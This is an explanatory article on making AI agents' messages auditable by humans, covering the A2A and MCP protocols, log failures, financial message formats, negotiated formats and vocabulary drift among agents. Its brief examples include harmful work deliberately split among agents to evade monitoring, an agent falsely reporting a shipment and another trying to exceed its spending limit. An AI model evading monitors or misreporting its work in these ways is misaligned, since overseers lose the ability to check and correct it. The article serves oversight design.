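# Keeping communication between AI agents auditable by humans

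## What makes communication between agents auditable

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and exchanging messages. Agents increasingly work in groups. An agent may start others, called subagents, to do parts of its task. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes such a team in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to several others that work in parallel. Agents with different owners also interact, and to do so they need an agent protocol, a published set of rules for how agents find each other, address messages and report results.

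AI agents can use messages to agree on a price or report that a job is finished, and people who took no part in the exchange may later have to establish what happened. Those people rely on an audit log, a record of messages and actions that someone other than the agents can check. Communication between agents is auditable when this log is complete, protected against alteration, understandable to a human and checkable against what the agents did.

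### One order, two protocols

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents communicate without knowing how each other work internally. Google published it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that more than 150 organizations support the protocol.

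Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has instructions to buy 500 pumps for at most 40 euros each, or 20,000 euros in total. A supplier's agent can sell them. The buyer's agent has one subagent that compares offers and one that checks the budget. The supplier's agent has one subagent for stock and one for delivery.

The buyer's agent first fetches the supplier's agent card, a file at a fixed place on the supplier's web domain that gives the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. It then sends a message, which under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* consists of an identifier, a role and one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. A single text part might contain the request for 500 pumps and the price limit. The supplier's agent opens a task with a unique number and moves it through a fixed set of states. If it needs a delivery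 date, it sets the task to "input required" and sends a question, which the buyer's agent answers under the same task number. When the task is "completed", the result arrives as an artifact, A2A's word for whatever a task produces. The artifact here is an order confirmation for 500 pumps at 39 euros each, 19,500 euros in all.

The supplier's stock subagent used a tool call to check whether the warehouse held 500 pumps. Tool calls commonly follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent sends the tool's name and a set of arguments, in a format the tool's owner has already published, and gets a result back. An example in the MCP documentation calls a weather tool with two arguments, San Francisco and imperial units. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the end of the opening handshake between the two sides, and since July 2026 each request has also carried its own protocol version and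 the name of the program that sent it. A single logged tool call is therefore fairly easy to understand by itself.

A message to another agent is less structured than a tool call. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to read a vehicle's error codes with a scanner and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether it has a part in stock. The scanner takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output, while the question to the supplier may turn into a negotiation in whatever words the two agents choose.

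A2A also leaves each agent closed to the other. The specification lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles: agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". There are good commercial reasons for this, since no supplier wants a customer's software to see its cost prices. But it means that a log of messages is not a log of reasons. The buyer's auditor can see that the supplier's agent offered 39 euros, and cannot see whether that figure came from a price list or from the buyer's own limit of 40. The answer, if there is one, lies in the supplier's agent's transcript, the full record of its run, which belongs to another company. Even a transcript may fall short, because a model's written reasoning does not give the full picture of why it made a decision, as Eadicicco (2026) explains in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their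 own language?*

### Four ways for the record to fail

A2A by itself does not produce a complete record. Under the specification, the agent performing a task decides which messages to keep in the task's history. It may leave out temporary notices and anything the two agents exchanged before the task existed. For a simple request, it may reply directly without opening a task. Suppose the supplier's agent mentioned, before opening the task, that 80 of the 500 pumps would be refurbished, and the buyer's agent accepted. The history may omit both messages. An auditor would then find nothing wrong, because the remaining messages are genuine, plainly worded, and consistent with the delivery note and the invoice.

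The same gap exists within each message. A message's envelope is the part that shows who sent it, to whom, when and about which task, as opposed to its content. An A2A message has no dedicated field for the time it was sent, and its role field identifies the sender only as the requesting or the responding side, so names and times have to come from the login and logging systems.

Even if the supplier's log holds every message, it can be falsified if someone at the supplier can edit it. A month after the sale, an employee could change both the buyer's limit and the agreed price to 45 euros, and the firm could bill 22,500 euros. Every message would still have a clear entry, and the log would match the invoice. An auditor could detect the change by comparing the log with the buyer's copy of the messages, or by checking a technical seal that the employee could not forge.

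A third problem, which can arise without any dishonesty, is that humans may not understand a record even when it is intact. Suppose the two agents have done business many times, and the order now includes the remark "r7 as before" in a free-text field, which can hold any wording. Both firms have kept all the messages unaltered, and the quantity and price match what arrived and what the buyer paid. But no employee of either firm knows whether "r7" is a packing instruction or a waiver of the warranty.

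Finally, the supplier's agent reports that 500 pumps have left the warehouse when only 460 have. Both logs contain the message, unaltered and in clear English, but neither includes or refers to the warehouse's dispatch record. An auditor can use these logs to prove what the agent reported, but not to find out whether it was true. The need for records of the events themselves is easy to overlook because a well-kept log of messages looks like a log of events.

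### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April, reach a somewhat different list. They start from the verdict that an auditor has to deliver and ask what it requires. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection on the supporting record. Each slot needs a property of its own, which gives five dimensions.

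| Dimension in Nian and colleagues | The auditor's question | Nearest of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Complete; checkable against actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Complete |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the action complied? | No direct counterpart |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Complete, across all agents and subagents |
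| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Unaltered |

The two lists agree on alteration, and Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the basis for their other four dimensions. Nian and colleagues are stricter about completeness. Lifecycle coverage means that the log must show failed attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs as well as the action that finally went through. Suppose the buyer's agent first tried to order at 43 euros, its budget subagent blocked the order, and the agent then tried again at 39 with a manager's consent. A log with only the second attempt would show a routine purchase and omit the agent's earlier attempt to exceed its limit.

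Policy checkability is the main addition. A log L can show that a rule π was followed, show that it was violated, or leave the question undecidable, which Nian and colleagues write as π(L) = ⊥. They prove that the outcome is ⊥ if any field needed to apply the rule is missing from every logged step that could bear on the rule, however many steps the log contains. Suppose the buyer's firm requires a manager's approval for orders above 15,000 euros. If the log's format has no place to record approvals, no number of entries about the pump order will settle whether anyone broke the rule. Whoever designs the log therefore has to know the rules first. Auditability is also relative, because Nian and colleagues define it for a given set of policies and minimum scores. A log that passes for one purpose can fail for another.

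Their list deliberately omits intelligibility. They consider interpretability as a sixth dimension but reject it, arguing that "record fidelity" largely covers it. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action, so a log that notes a database query but omits its arguments scores badly. This is reasonable for the things they mostly have in mind, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, where each field has a name and a known kind of content. It works much less well for conversation. The remark "r7 as before" has perfect fidelity because every character is recorded, but it is useless to a reader. Where agents bargain in free text, intelligibility needs to be a separate condition.

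Responsibility is hard to trace in the pump order, as in most work by groups of agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates to a second agent, which uses a third party's software to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the request that started the chain. In the pump order, the supplier's delivery subagent books a lorry, and its log may contain no trace of the buyer. Separate logging makes this likely. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, notes that a single request can now pass from one agent to another over A2A and then through a gateway to MCP tools, with separate instruments on each layer. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that a group of agents may not be monitorable even if every member is. It cites GTG-1002, an incident in which Anthropic's monitoring failed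 because the harmful work had been deliberately split up among agents.

### How much there is to read

A record can meet all four conditions and still be far too long to read in full. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, or 1,200 messages of 100 words each. If a company's agents exchange a million such messages a day, reading them all would take 834 people, even if none of them paused to think or look anything up.

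If the two agents and their four subagents needed 40 messages for the pump order, one person could read them all in 16 minutes. But a million messages a day would make 25,000 orders of that size, and somebody has to choose which ones to read. Investigators of a known incident have a starting point for that choice, which a firm with no known incident lacks. METR, a nonprofit research group, examined about 1,300 reasoning transcripts in its inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, according to Eadicicco.

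It is hard to tell whether a million messages a day is realistic, because the published figures for 2026 mostly measure web traffic, software downloads and queries rather than messages between agents. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in June that agents had overtaken people as a source of web traffic. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from the security firm HUMAN for October, when Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of requests from agents, and 85% of requests went to product and search pages. These are shares of website visits, given without a total. The July announcement from Model Context Protocol reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits, but not how often agents call tools. It also quotes a director at the software company Honeycomb, who puts agents' share of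 its monthly interactive queries at nearly 20%.

A mathematical project better shows how much text agents can produce in a single job. In 2026 a team of agents running an Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic put the output at about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the work, reported that it took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, the output comes to 4.5 billion words, which would take one person 37,500 days to read at 120,000 words a day. Reading it all within the 11 days would have taken about 3,400 people.

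Most of that output was presumably code and reasoning, and only a small part was messages between agents. If messages made up one word in a hundred, 34 people could have read them all as they were written, which is a large but plausible staff for one project. Nobody had to read the proof to trust it, because a program called Lean checked every step. No such program exists for the pump order, where the question may be whether the buyer's agent agreed to 80 refurbished pumps.

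## Message formats with meanings fixed in advance

A simple program could check much of the pump order if the two agents wrote it in a format whose fields had agreed meanings. Financial firms have exchanged orders and payments this way for decades. Their messages look even more cryptic than "r7 as before", but anyone can look up the codes in a published dictionary, and the meanings do not depend on what two firms did last time.

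### A share order in FIX

Brokers, fund managers and exchanges send each other orders in the Financial Information eXchange protocol, or FIX. In its original encoding a message is a string of fields, each with a number (the tag), an equals sign and a value. FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020) contains a sample order for shares in IBM. Without its settlement details and some other fields it looks like this, with vertical bars in place of an invisible separator:

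```
35=D | 49=AFUNDMGR | 56=ABROKER | 11=12345 | 55=IBM | 54=1 |
60=2003061501:14:49 | 38=5000 | 40=1 | 44=15.75 | 15=USD
```

Tags 49 and 56 identify the sender and the receiver, and tag 15 gives the currency. The rest of the order reads as follows.

| Tag | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Message type | D | A new order for one security |
| 11 | Order identifier | 12345 | The client's own reference |
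| 54 | Side | 1 | Buy |
| 38 | Quantity | 5000 | 5,000 shares |
| 40 | Order type | 1 | Trade at the market price |
| 44 | Price | 15.75 | 15.75 dollars a share |
| 60 | Time | 2003061501:14:49 | 15 June 2003, 01:14:49 |
| 58 | Text | absent here | Any remark, in any wording |

Banks, exchanges and software firms publish guides that make these meanings more exact. Saxo Bank's *Custom Tags* requires clients to give every order a unique identifier of at most 64 characters. OnixS, which sells FIX software, defines tag 60 as the time when the trader or trading system released the order. It also says that an order must give either a number of shares or a sum of money, but not both. A program can check every order against rules like these and stop a faulty one before anybody acts on it.

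The sample could also mislead an auditor. Tag 40 marks it as a market order, which the broker should fill at whatever price the market offers, but tag 44 gives a price of 15.75 dollars. An auditor who looked only at tag 44 would conclude that the fund manager refused to pay more than that. Cboe, which runs exchanges, accepts such an order and ignores the price, but another exchange might reject it. The auditor therefore needs the receiving firm's rules as well as the FIX dictionary.

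FIX has a version of the "r7" problem too, because firms add private tags to the common ones. Fund managers can spend months working out what a broker's tags mean before they can use AI tools on the data, according to FIX Trading Community's *FIX targets ‘machine-usable’ execution tags for AI agents*. The organization's AI working group is drafting common tags to replace some of the private ones, including a tag for whether a machine made the decisions about executing an order.

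### A payment in ISO 20022

For payments, banks use ISO 20022, an international standard whose field names are abbreviated English words. When the buyer pays for the pumps, the central part of its payment order could look like this:

```
<EndToEndId>ORDER-0417</EndToEndId>
<InstdAmt Ccy="EUR">19500.00</InstdAmt>
<Cdtr>
  <Nm>EXAMPLE PUMPS GMBH</Nm>
  <PstlAdr>
    <TwnNm>HAMBURG</TwnNm>
    <Ctry>DE</Ctry>
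  </PstlAdr>
</Cdtr>
<RmtInf>
  <Ustrd>500 pumps, order 0417</Ustrd>
</RmtInf>
```

EndToEndId is a reference that the payer chooses and that stays with the payment until it reaches the payee. InstdAmt is the amount the payer told its bank to send. Cdtr is the creditor, who receives the money, and PstlAdr is the creditor's postal address. RmtInf explains what the payment is for. Here it contains Ustrd, an unstructured line where the payer may write anything, although the standard also has separate fields for details such as an invoice number.

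These names come from a shared data dictionary, which defines "creditor" once for the customer's payment order, the messages between banks and the account statement. An auditor can therefore follow the supplier through a chain of different messages without working out each time who owes money to whom.

### Who changes the dictionaries

Fixed meanings sometimes have to change, and the log is only useful if auditors can find out which meaning applied on a given day. In ISO 20022, a registration authority runs the dictionary and publishes its releases, archives and change history, according to iTeh Standards' *Financial services* (2025). iTeh Standards' *Financial services* (2026) adds that any organization may propose a new element or an update. ISO 20022's *Business Model Maintenance* requires anyone who wants to change an underlying business concept to supply a proposed name and definition.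 Changes to the messages themselves follow a yearly cycle. ISO 20022 requires detailed change requests by 21 August, and groups of experts then evaluate them.

FIX changes faster. The FIX Trading Community's *FIX Protocol Extension Packs* explains that the Global Technical Committee works from requests by members and working groups and publishes each batch of changes, called an "extension pack", as soon as it is ready. According to Klein's *GTC Update*, there have been more than 200 packs since December 2013, or more than one a month.

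Retiring a version means different things in FIX and Swift. FIX's technical director, Hanno Klein, explains in *Supported Versions of the FIX Protocol* that the only versions with support are FIX 4.2 and FIX 4.4, which no longer change, and FIX Latest, which is still growing. Firms may go on using FIX 5.0 or any other unsupported version, but nobody will correct its errors. The organization can do little to stop them, because firms connect to each other directly and not through a network it runs. The same is true of A2A. Swift runs a network over which banks send payment instructions, so it can refuse messages in a format it has withdrawn.

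Both systems therefore leave auditors with old records in old formats, so a log should store the format version alongside each message. The field that appears to hold the version may not be enough. In FIX, tag 8 at the start of a message used to show the version, but since FIX 5.0 it has contained "FIXT.1.1", which identifies only the layer that manages the connection. The version of the business content now has its own tag, 1128.

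### The slow removal of free-text addresses

Swift's older payment formats, known as MT, dated from the 1970s and relied heavily on free text. Swift withdrew them on 22 November 2025, according to BeInCrypto. Swift (2026) reported that by August 2026 banks were sending more than 98% of payment instructions in ISO 20022. But banks may still send payment cancellations in MT, because Swift has postponed the requirement to use a newer process until November 2027.

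Moving to ISO 20022 did not by itself remove the free text, since a bank could still copy an address into the new message as one long line. In 2023 the banks agreed that from November 2026 every address would need separate fields for at least the town and the country. A person can read an address in either form, but a program cannot reliably interpret free text. Software that screens payments for sanctioned countries can check a country field, but if it has to search a line of free text, it might stop a payment to someone who lives in Cuba Street, London.

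The banks missed the deadline for dropping unstructured addresses. In March 2026 Swift reported that about 65% of payment messages still contained them, but said that it could offer no fallback and that the deadline must stand. On 27 August, after banks in several countries asked for more time, Swift postponed the change and promised to announce new timing by December. The Federal Reserve moved its own payment system's matching release to November 2027, according to PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps* (2026).

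Free text has still become less common. PYMNTS reports that 58.3% of payers' addresses and 59.3% of payees' were unstructured in July. Swift's *Unstructured address data is being removed. Are you ready?* gives 46.5% and 49.6% for October. Many of the remaining addresses are hybrids, which have fields for town and country, followed by up to two 70-character lines of free text. Hybr
ids would still be allowed after the reform is complete.

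The delay arises mainly because companies keep their suppliers' addresses as single lines in their accounting software, although the message format has had the necessary fields all along. Neither Swift nor the receiving bank can reliably split those lines into fields later. A language model could split most of them correctly, but its mistakes would look exactly like addresses that someone had checked.

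### The pump order written twice

The buyer's agent might place its order in prose:

> That works for us. Please go ahead with the 500 at 39 each, to the Hamburg site by 14 May. We can live with 80 refurbished ones if they carry the full warranty. Packing r7 as before.

The same order in a structured format might look like this:

```
message_type:  order
order_id:      0417
item:          pump P20
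quantity:      500
unit_price:    39.00
currency:      EUR
deliver_to:    Hamburg site
deliver_by:    2027-05-14
approved_by:   manager 112
text:          80 may be refurbished with full warranty.
               Packing r7 as before.
```

A simple program, one that follows fixed rules and contains no language model, gets very different results from the two.

| Question | From the prose | From the structured order |
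|---|---|---|
| How many pumps did the buyer order? | Uncertain: the message contains 500, 39, 14 and 80 | 500 |
| Does the total exceed 15,000 euros? | No answer | Yes: 500 × 39 = 19,500 |
| Does the record name a manager who approved it? | No answer | Yes, manager 112 |
| When is delivery due? | Uncertain: 14 May of which year? | 14 May 2027 |
| May some of the pumps be refurbished? | No answer | No answer |
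| What does "r7" mean? | No answer | No answer |

The program could run the first four checks on all 25,000 orders in a day's traffic and pick out every large order without an approval, leaving the auditor very little to read. A language model could answer the first five questions from either version, but then the auditor has to trust the model.

The structured order can't describe the refurbished pumps because nobody designed a field for them. This order mixes new pumps with refurbished ones and attaches a warranty to the deal, so a single field for the condition of the goods would not help much. The format would need separate order lines, each with its own quantity, condition and warranty. These are easy to add once someone has seen the problem. Until then, the agents have to put the terms in the text field or leave them out, and the text field can contradict the rest of the order. If it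 read "make it 480 after all", the format would need a rule about which number counts.

Some content does not fit into predefined fields. The buyer's agent may need to explain why it prefers a later delivery, or to say that it is unsure whether the pumps suit salt water. A designer could add a list of reasons or a confidence score, but agents would then choose the closest available option, and the record would look more precise than the reasoning behind it. A shipping report can also be false even when it uses the correct fields.

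### Beliefs and commitments

The fields so far describe things such as prices, dates and parties, but agents also need to know what a message is meant to do. "500 pumps by 14 May" could be a question, an offer, a promise or a report. In the 1990s researchers designed languages around these different purposes. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American research programme on sharing knowledge between computer systems. Each KQML message begins with a word for the type of act, such as "tell", "ask-one" or "achieve", and has fields for the sender, the receiver, the content, the language of the content and the vocabulary it uses. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, followed in 1997 with a similar language, FIPA-ACL.

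FIPA-ACL gave its acts exact definitions in logic. An agent i may "inform" an agent j of a statement φ only if

B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)

B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. The second half means that i does not believe that j already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief either way (Bif) or a leaning (Uif). The intended result is B<sub>j</sub>φ, that j comes to believe φ. This fairly describes sincere, useful speech and suits designers who want their agents to reason about when to speak.

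An auditor can do little with this definition. Suppose the supplier's agent tells the buyer that 500 pumps have shipped, but the dispatch record shows 460. The agent complied with the first half of the definition if it misread the warehouse data and believed the figure, and broke the rule if it knew the figure was wrong, but the message is the same in both cases. Munindar Singh (1998) made this objection in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, arguing that outsiders cannot tell whether an agent has complied with a language defined by private mental states. The problem is no smaller with language models. Even a perfect method for reading a model's beliefs would not help the buyer's auditor, because the supplier's agent runs on another company's computers.

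Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. Researchers usually write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes about. The supplier's offer would create

C(supplier, buyer, buyer pays 19,500 euros, supplier delivers 500 pumps by 14 May)

When the buyer pays, the condition is met and the supplier owes the delivery outright. Delivery discharges the commitment, and the buyer can also release the supplier from it. If neither happens by the end of 14 May, the supplier has broken it. A program with the messages, the payment record and the delivery record can work out the state of every commitment on any date without knowing what either agent was thinking.

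Reports can work in the same way. By stating that 500 pumps have shipped, the supplier commits itself to the truth of the statement, and if it is false, the dispatch record is enough to show the breach. The record cannot show whether the agent lied or made a mistake. This matters less to a buyer who is owed 40 pumps, but an investigator deciding whether to trust the agent again still needs the transcript.

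A commitment also requires both sides to agree on which messages create it. A2A, for instance, shows both sides when a task is marked "completed", but does not define what the supplier owes if the task turns out to be unfinished. The two firms would have to agree on that separately.

### Formats that agents write for themselves

KQML and FIPA-ACL required programmers to build the language into every agent. Agents built on language models can instead request a format in an ordinary message. In an example from *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an AI travel agent sends a travel blog's agent a plain-English request for popular beach destinations, with the answer to be given in JSON, a common notation for named fields. A program can easily parse the reply, but its meaning may still be unclear, since a field called "popularity" with the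 value 8 could be a rank or a score.

Agora, a protocol described in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), lets agents begin in ordinary language and negotiate a format once an exchange is frequent enough to justify one. The agents write the format down in a protocol document, a plain-text description of the fields and their meanings. They refer to the document by its hash, a short code computed from the whole text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash.

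Every later message contains the document's hash, the content and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. The receiver checks that the download produces the same hash. If it already has a program for that format, it answers without using a language model. Otherwise its model reads the document and replies, and may write a program for next time. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that agents can also reuse documents from others they have never dealt with, and that no central authority is involved.

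Marro and colleagues first tested this with two agents, one that managed bookings for guided tours of London and one that supplied weather forecasts. After several forecasts in prose, the agents agreed that a request would contain a location and a date. The reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rain or snow in millimetres, and one of four words: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. The format had no word for a thunderstorm. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in prose cost $0.020 on average, so the format saved money from the third use.

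In the second test, 85 agents made requests and 15 offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. A thousand requests cost $36.23 in ordinary language and $7.67 with Agora. The test used 2024 models at 2024 prices, and some agents made far more requests than others, which gives a negotiated format more chances to save money. Agora should be cheaper in other settings too, since running a short program costs almost nothing compared with running a large model.

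The saving gives agents a financial reason to move away from prose, and Agora shows that they can do so without their messages becoming unreadable. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the design as a gradual convergence from open dialogue to fully specified exchanges, which are arguably better for an auditor. With the hash, the auditor can prove years later that a document defining a format is the one the agents used. But a lost document can't be recovered from its hash, so the log has to keep the documents as well as the messages.

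Two weaknesses remain. The agents in both tests negotiated their formats without human involvement, so it may be that no one read the definitions, even though they were readable. Each agent also writes its own program from the document, and a bug could make that program treat a price as euros when the document specifies dollars. The log would then show the agreed meaning instead of the one the program used.

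A firm could deal with the first weakness by having a person approve each document before its agents use it. This is far less work than reading messages. If one format covers 10,000 orders, an auditor learns more from an hour spent on its definition than from an hour spent on 150 of the orders. This approach fails if agents write a new format for every small variation, which nothing in Agora prevents. FIX has three supported versions, but a large network of agents could easily produce thousands of documents whose differences nobody has compared.

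### Rules and vocabularies written by people

In other recent designs, humans still write the definitions. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) has a human expert write an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. A language model then uses the ontology to work out which agents the job needs, what each may see, and which rules must always hold. Sterling divides the work this way because research has found models worse than people at creating ontologies, while one set of benchmarks found them better at reasoning over a finished one.

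The agents cannot change anything directly. Each sends a proposal to a central component, which checks it against the rules and accepts or refuses it. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sum is within the budget, but if the agents acted independently they would overspend by $5,000. The central component receives both proposals and refuses the second. It adds exactly one entry to the log for every decision, and for a refusal the entry includes the rule the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the rules hold and the log is complete whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them.

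The proof covers only the rules as written, so if the expert forgets that shipping costs count towards the budget, the system will enforce the wrong limit. The system also depends on outside reports, such as delivery notices, which the proof assumes are accurate. Sterling has applied the design to medical billing and to the disclosure of security flaws, which both already have many written rules. An ontology would be harder to write for two firms that are still working out what they want from each other.

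Fixed formats can also cover human decisions. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, observe that when a person corrects an agent's draft, the correction usually ends up in a chat thread or a ticket comment, if anyone records it at all. CHAP, which is still a draft standard, records such events in a structured form. A correction contains the exact changes, the reason for them and a hash. An agent that declines to decide sends a message saying so, which an auditor can tell apart from a crash or a missed deadline. The log of the pump order would then show that a manager approved it, and what the manager saw and changed.

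### How much flexibility to give up

People use language-model agents largely because the agents can handle requests that nobody foresaw, and a rigid format limits that ability. Marro and colleagues describe a trilemma in which no single format does well on all three goals: covering every kind of message, keeping costs low, and being easy for others to adopt. Their example of a rigid format is a British standard for sharing bank data, which developers find easy to implement but can express only a narrow range of banking facts.

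The financial standards give this objection some support. FIX needs more than one extension pack a month, and brokers still invent private tags. Fixed formats are also brittle. In the model address on Swift's own guidance page, the opening and closing labels around the street name do not match. A person or a language model can read the address despite the error, but a program that checks the syntax would reject the whole message.

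Agents need not do business in prose. FIX and ISO 20022 both combine fixed fields with free text, and FIX also allows new content in a form between the two. FIX Trading Community's *Algorithmic Trading & AI* describes a group of fields for named parameters, which firms use to send the settings of a trading algorithm. Agents are also better suited than people to such formats, because a language model can easily fill in twenty fields that a person would find tedious. Fixed fields also leave less room for hidden messages and let regulators compare two firms' reports of the same trade.

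One workable test is to require a field for anything that changes what one party owes the other, and for any approval that the firm's rules require. Explanations, questions and suggestions can stay in prose. If no field fits a new term, the agents should pass the message to a person, and the term should not bind anyone until that person has agreed. Under this rule, the 80 refurbished pumps would have held up the order, perhaps for a day. A firm that buys thousands of cheap parts might prefer to accept the risk of unreviewed terms rather than such delays.

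The rule would make little sense for the subagents in a programming team, which mostly exchange findings and ideas. They have no obligations to each other, and forcing a half-formed theory about a bug into fixed fields would lose most of what is useful in it. A structured envelope and plain prose are probably enough for these subagents, with fields for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing software.

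When agents use fields, how often they rely on the free-text field shows how well the format is working. Swift tracks the share of addresses that are still unstructured, and a firm could track the share of its agents' orders that include free text. If the word "refurbished" appears in the remarks of one order in fifty, the format needs a field for it.

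## How agents' shared vocabulary drifts away from human readers

Even with good formats, agents will write some free text to each other. Agents that interact often can shorten phrases, coin names and use familiar words in new senses. Researchers call this language drift, a gradual shift away from ordinary human usage in what agents' words mean or how they write. It can happen without any plan or wish for secrecy, and "r7 as before" could easily have come about this way.

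### How a word wins without anyone choosing it

Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues described a simple model of this process, called the naming game, in a 2006 physics paper. A group of agents has to name one thing. Each agent keeps a list of names for it, which starts empty. In each encounter, a randomly chosen speaker and listener meet. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list.

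Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, need a name for a certain way of packing pumps.

| Encounter | Name used | Listener knows it? | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | double-box | No | double-box | double-box | empty | empty |
| 2. C to D | r7 | No | double-box | double-box | r7 | r7 |
| 3. B to C | double-box | No | double-box | double-box | r7, double-box | r7 |
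| 4. D to A | r7 | No | double-box, r7 | double-box | r7, double-box | r7 |
| 5. C to A | r7 | Yes | r7 | double-box | r7 | r7 |
| 6. A to B | r7 | No | r7 | double-box, r7 | r7 | r7 |
| 7. D to B | r7 | Yes | r7 | r7 | r7 | r7 |

The fifth encounter mattered most. C had stored both names and happened to pick "r7". If it had picked "double-box", A and C would have deleted "r7", and three of the four agents would have been using a name that a warehouse worker could understand, but the rules give no advantage to such names.

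In a large group, the number of competing names rises and then drops sharply. The total number of encounters needed for agreement grows roughly as N<sup>1.5</sup>, where N is the number of agents, so a group 100 times as large needs about ten times as many encounters per agent. Baronchelli's (2026) essay *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* adds that the switch to a single name becomes more abrupt as the group grows.

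The essay also describes a 2015 experiment in which Damon Centola and Baronchelli paired people to name the same face and paid them when their names matched. Participants saw their partner's choice but not which names the rest of the group was using. One name spread to everybody when anyone could be paired with anyone, but different local names could survive when a network restricted the pairings. Local names make more work for an auditor, who then needs a separate glossary for each part of the network.

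### The same game with language models

In 2025 Baronchelli's group tried a version of the game on language models. Two agents at a time each chose a name from a fixed list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. Shared names emerged without a leader. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, reports that the results held for three versions of Meta's Llama and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

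The groups also developed biases that single agents did not have. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent with no history picks X and Y equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that picked X sticks with it 60% of the time, while an agent that picked Y switches to X 60% of the time. Every mismatch involves one of each, so both then favour X, and the group leans towards X from the second round. Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this bias, because it would pick X only half the time.

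In later work that Baronchelli summarizes, changing the number of agents in a group could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the preference that individual agents showed. So a firm that tests five agents and finds their messages clear can't assume that messages among fifty agents will also be clear.

Agents can also agree on words that they have made up. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, asked groups of two to twenty agents to name pictures of alien creatures, rocks and objects for which English has no words. Agreement followed an S-shaped curve,

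G(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − T<sub>0.5</sub>)))

where G is the degree of agreement after T rounds, T<sub>0.5</sub> is the round at which it reaches one half, and k sets how steeply it rises. Two agents with three pictures needed 16 rounds on average to reach 95% agreement, and twenty agents with ten pictures needed 4,572. The early rounds produced a burst of words, most of which soon disappeared. An auditor who opens a log from that period would find many names for each thing and could not tell which would last.

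Agents running the newest models readily coin shared names. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, put agents in groups of four. Groups running GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3 Flash ended up with a shared coined name in every session, and groups running Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 96% of sessions. Groups running open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in between 0% and 60% of sessions. The threshold was low, since only two of the four agents had to report the same name in an interview at the end.

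Putting many agents in one place is not enough for them to form shared conventions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, which summarizes the first large study of the site, reports that these agents did not learn from each other. Baronchelli expects conventions to form where agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate. A purchasing agent and its regular supplier meet these conditions much better than two strangers on Moltbook.

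### Agents that started with no language at all

Language models start from human language. Earlier researchers studied neural networks that started with meaningless symbols, and so learned what kind of language agents develop when nothing ties it to human language.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) used a referential game. A sender saw two pictures, knew which one was the target, and sent a single symbol. A receiver saw the same two pictures and had to pick the target, and both earned a reward if the receiver chose correctly. The agents learned to succeed almost every time. The researchers could bring the symbols closer to human categories by also training the sender to label pictures.

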